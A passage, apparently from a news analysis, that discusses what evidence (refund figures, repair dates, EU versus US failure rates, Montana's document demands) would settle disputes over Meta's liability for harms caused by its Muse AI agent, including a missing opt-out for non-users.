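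Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. If trust and liability work as he describes, Meta should be paying for a large share of the losses its agent causes, including those of non-users. Refund and complaint figures would show whether it is. It should also be fixing problems that affect outsiders about as quickly as those that affect customers. Meta repaired the flaw in Muse's Mac app within a day, while people whose friends have told Muse about them still can't opt out. But the missing opt-out is part of how the product works rather than a bug, so comparing these two cases proves little. A list of reported faults, with repair dates and who was at risk, would be a much fairer test.

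The EU launch offers another comparison, because Meta will soon run similar agents there under stricter rules on liability and personal data. Zuckerberg's case will look stronger if failure rates are the same in Europe and the US and the European version only gets new features later, but the critics' case will look stronger if Meta adds protections in Europe that it could already have offered Americans. Researchers can compare failure rates only if Meta publishes them or a regulator obtains them, and the documents Montana has demanded may not become public unless the state sues.
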